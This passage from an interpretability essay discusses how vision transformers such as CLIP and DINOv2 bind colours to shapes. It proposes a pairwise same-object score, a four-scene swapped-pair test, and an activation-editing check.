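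There is some evidence for this reply in real networks. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes are close to sums of whole-object vectors, but they found no rule that predicts the vector for a new combination. In scenes of 18 objects, Huang and colleagues used a linear probe on DINOv2's summary vector and could recover almost no information about which features belonged together. Directions for bound objects are therefore most plausible when there are few objects and a researcher can list the possible combinations in advance.

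### What a method has to add

To report which features belong together, a method needs location, a term for pairs of patches, or components for whole objects. With location, one averages each score over the patches of one object, which requires an outline of that object. A pairwise term can do without outlines:

*S*(red, car) = Σᵢ Σⱼ red(*i*) *G*(*i*, *j*) car(*j*),

where *G*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that patches *i* and *j* lie on the same object. The quadratic probe of Li and colleagues could supply it. Simple overlap is the special case in which *G* is 1 for a patch with itself and 0 for any other pair. If the door of a car is red, the wheel indicates "car" and *G* is 0.9 between them, the overlap is 0 but the pairwise score is 0.9. The weaknesses of the same-object signal carry over, so the score would be less reliable for distant patches and for two cars side by side.

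Wattenberg and Viégas also propose training a dictionary on the differences between tokens, to find entries that represent relations. In a vision transformer, many of these entries might only record that one patch is to the left of another. Components that represent whole objects avoid this problem, but they should be built from shared parts, as in Huang and colleagues' probe, which has one matrix per colour and one per shape. Otherwise every combination of properties again needs its own entry.

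### A swapped-pair test

A test of such a method should keep the features fixed and change only the pairing. It should also vary the side on which each object appears, because an entry for "red on the left" could otherwise pass as one for "red square". Four scenes are enough for each pair of colours and shapes:

| scene, from left to right | red | red on the left | square on the left | red square |
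|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue square, red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle, red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method passes if its score for "red square" is higher in both scenes with a red square than in either scene without one. Random scores would pass one time in six. No weighted sum of the first three columns can pass, because in each column the two scenes with a red square have the same total as the two without.

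As in the behavioural tests, the method should first succeed with single objects. It must also not learn the answer from the test. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* warns that an expressive probe can fit structure that is not readily available in the features. Researchers should therefore choose the entries and thresholds on separate images, keep them fixed, leave some colour-shape combinations out of any training, and run the same procedure on an untrained network. They should also repeat the test with objects that touch, objects that overlap, and objects large enough for their colour and outline to fall in different patches.

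To test an edit, a researcher would start with an image of a red square and a red circle, edit the activations to make the square blue, and compare the result with the activations for two real images. The edited activations should be closer to those for a blue square and a red circle than to those for a red square and a blue circle, and the reverse should hold when the edit targets the circle. In a vision-language model, the researcher should also ask for the colours of both objects, since an edit that turned everything blue would still give the right answer for the square.
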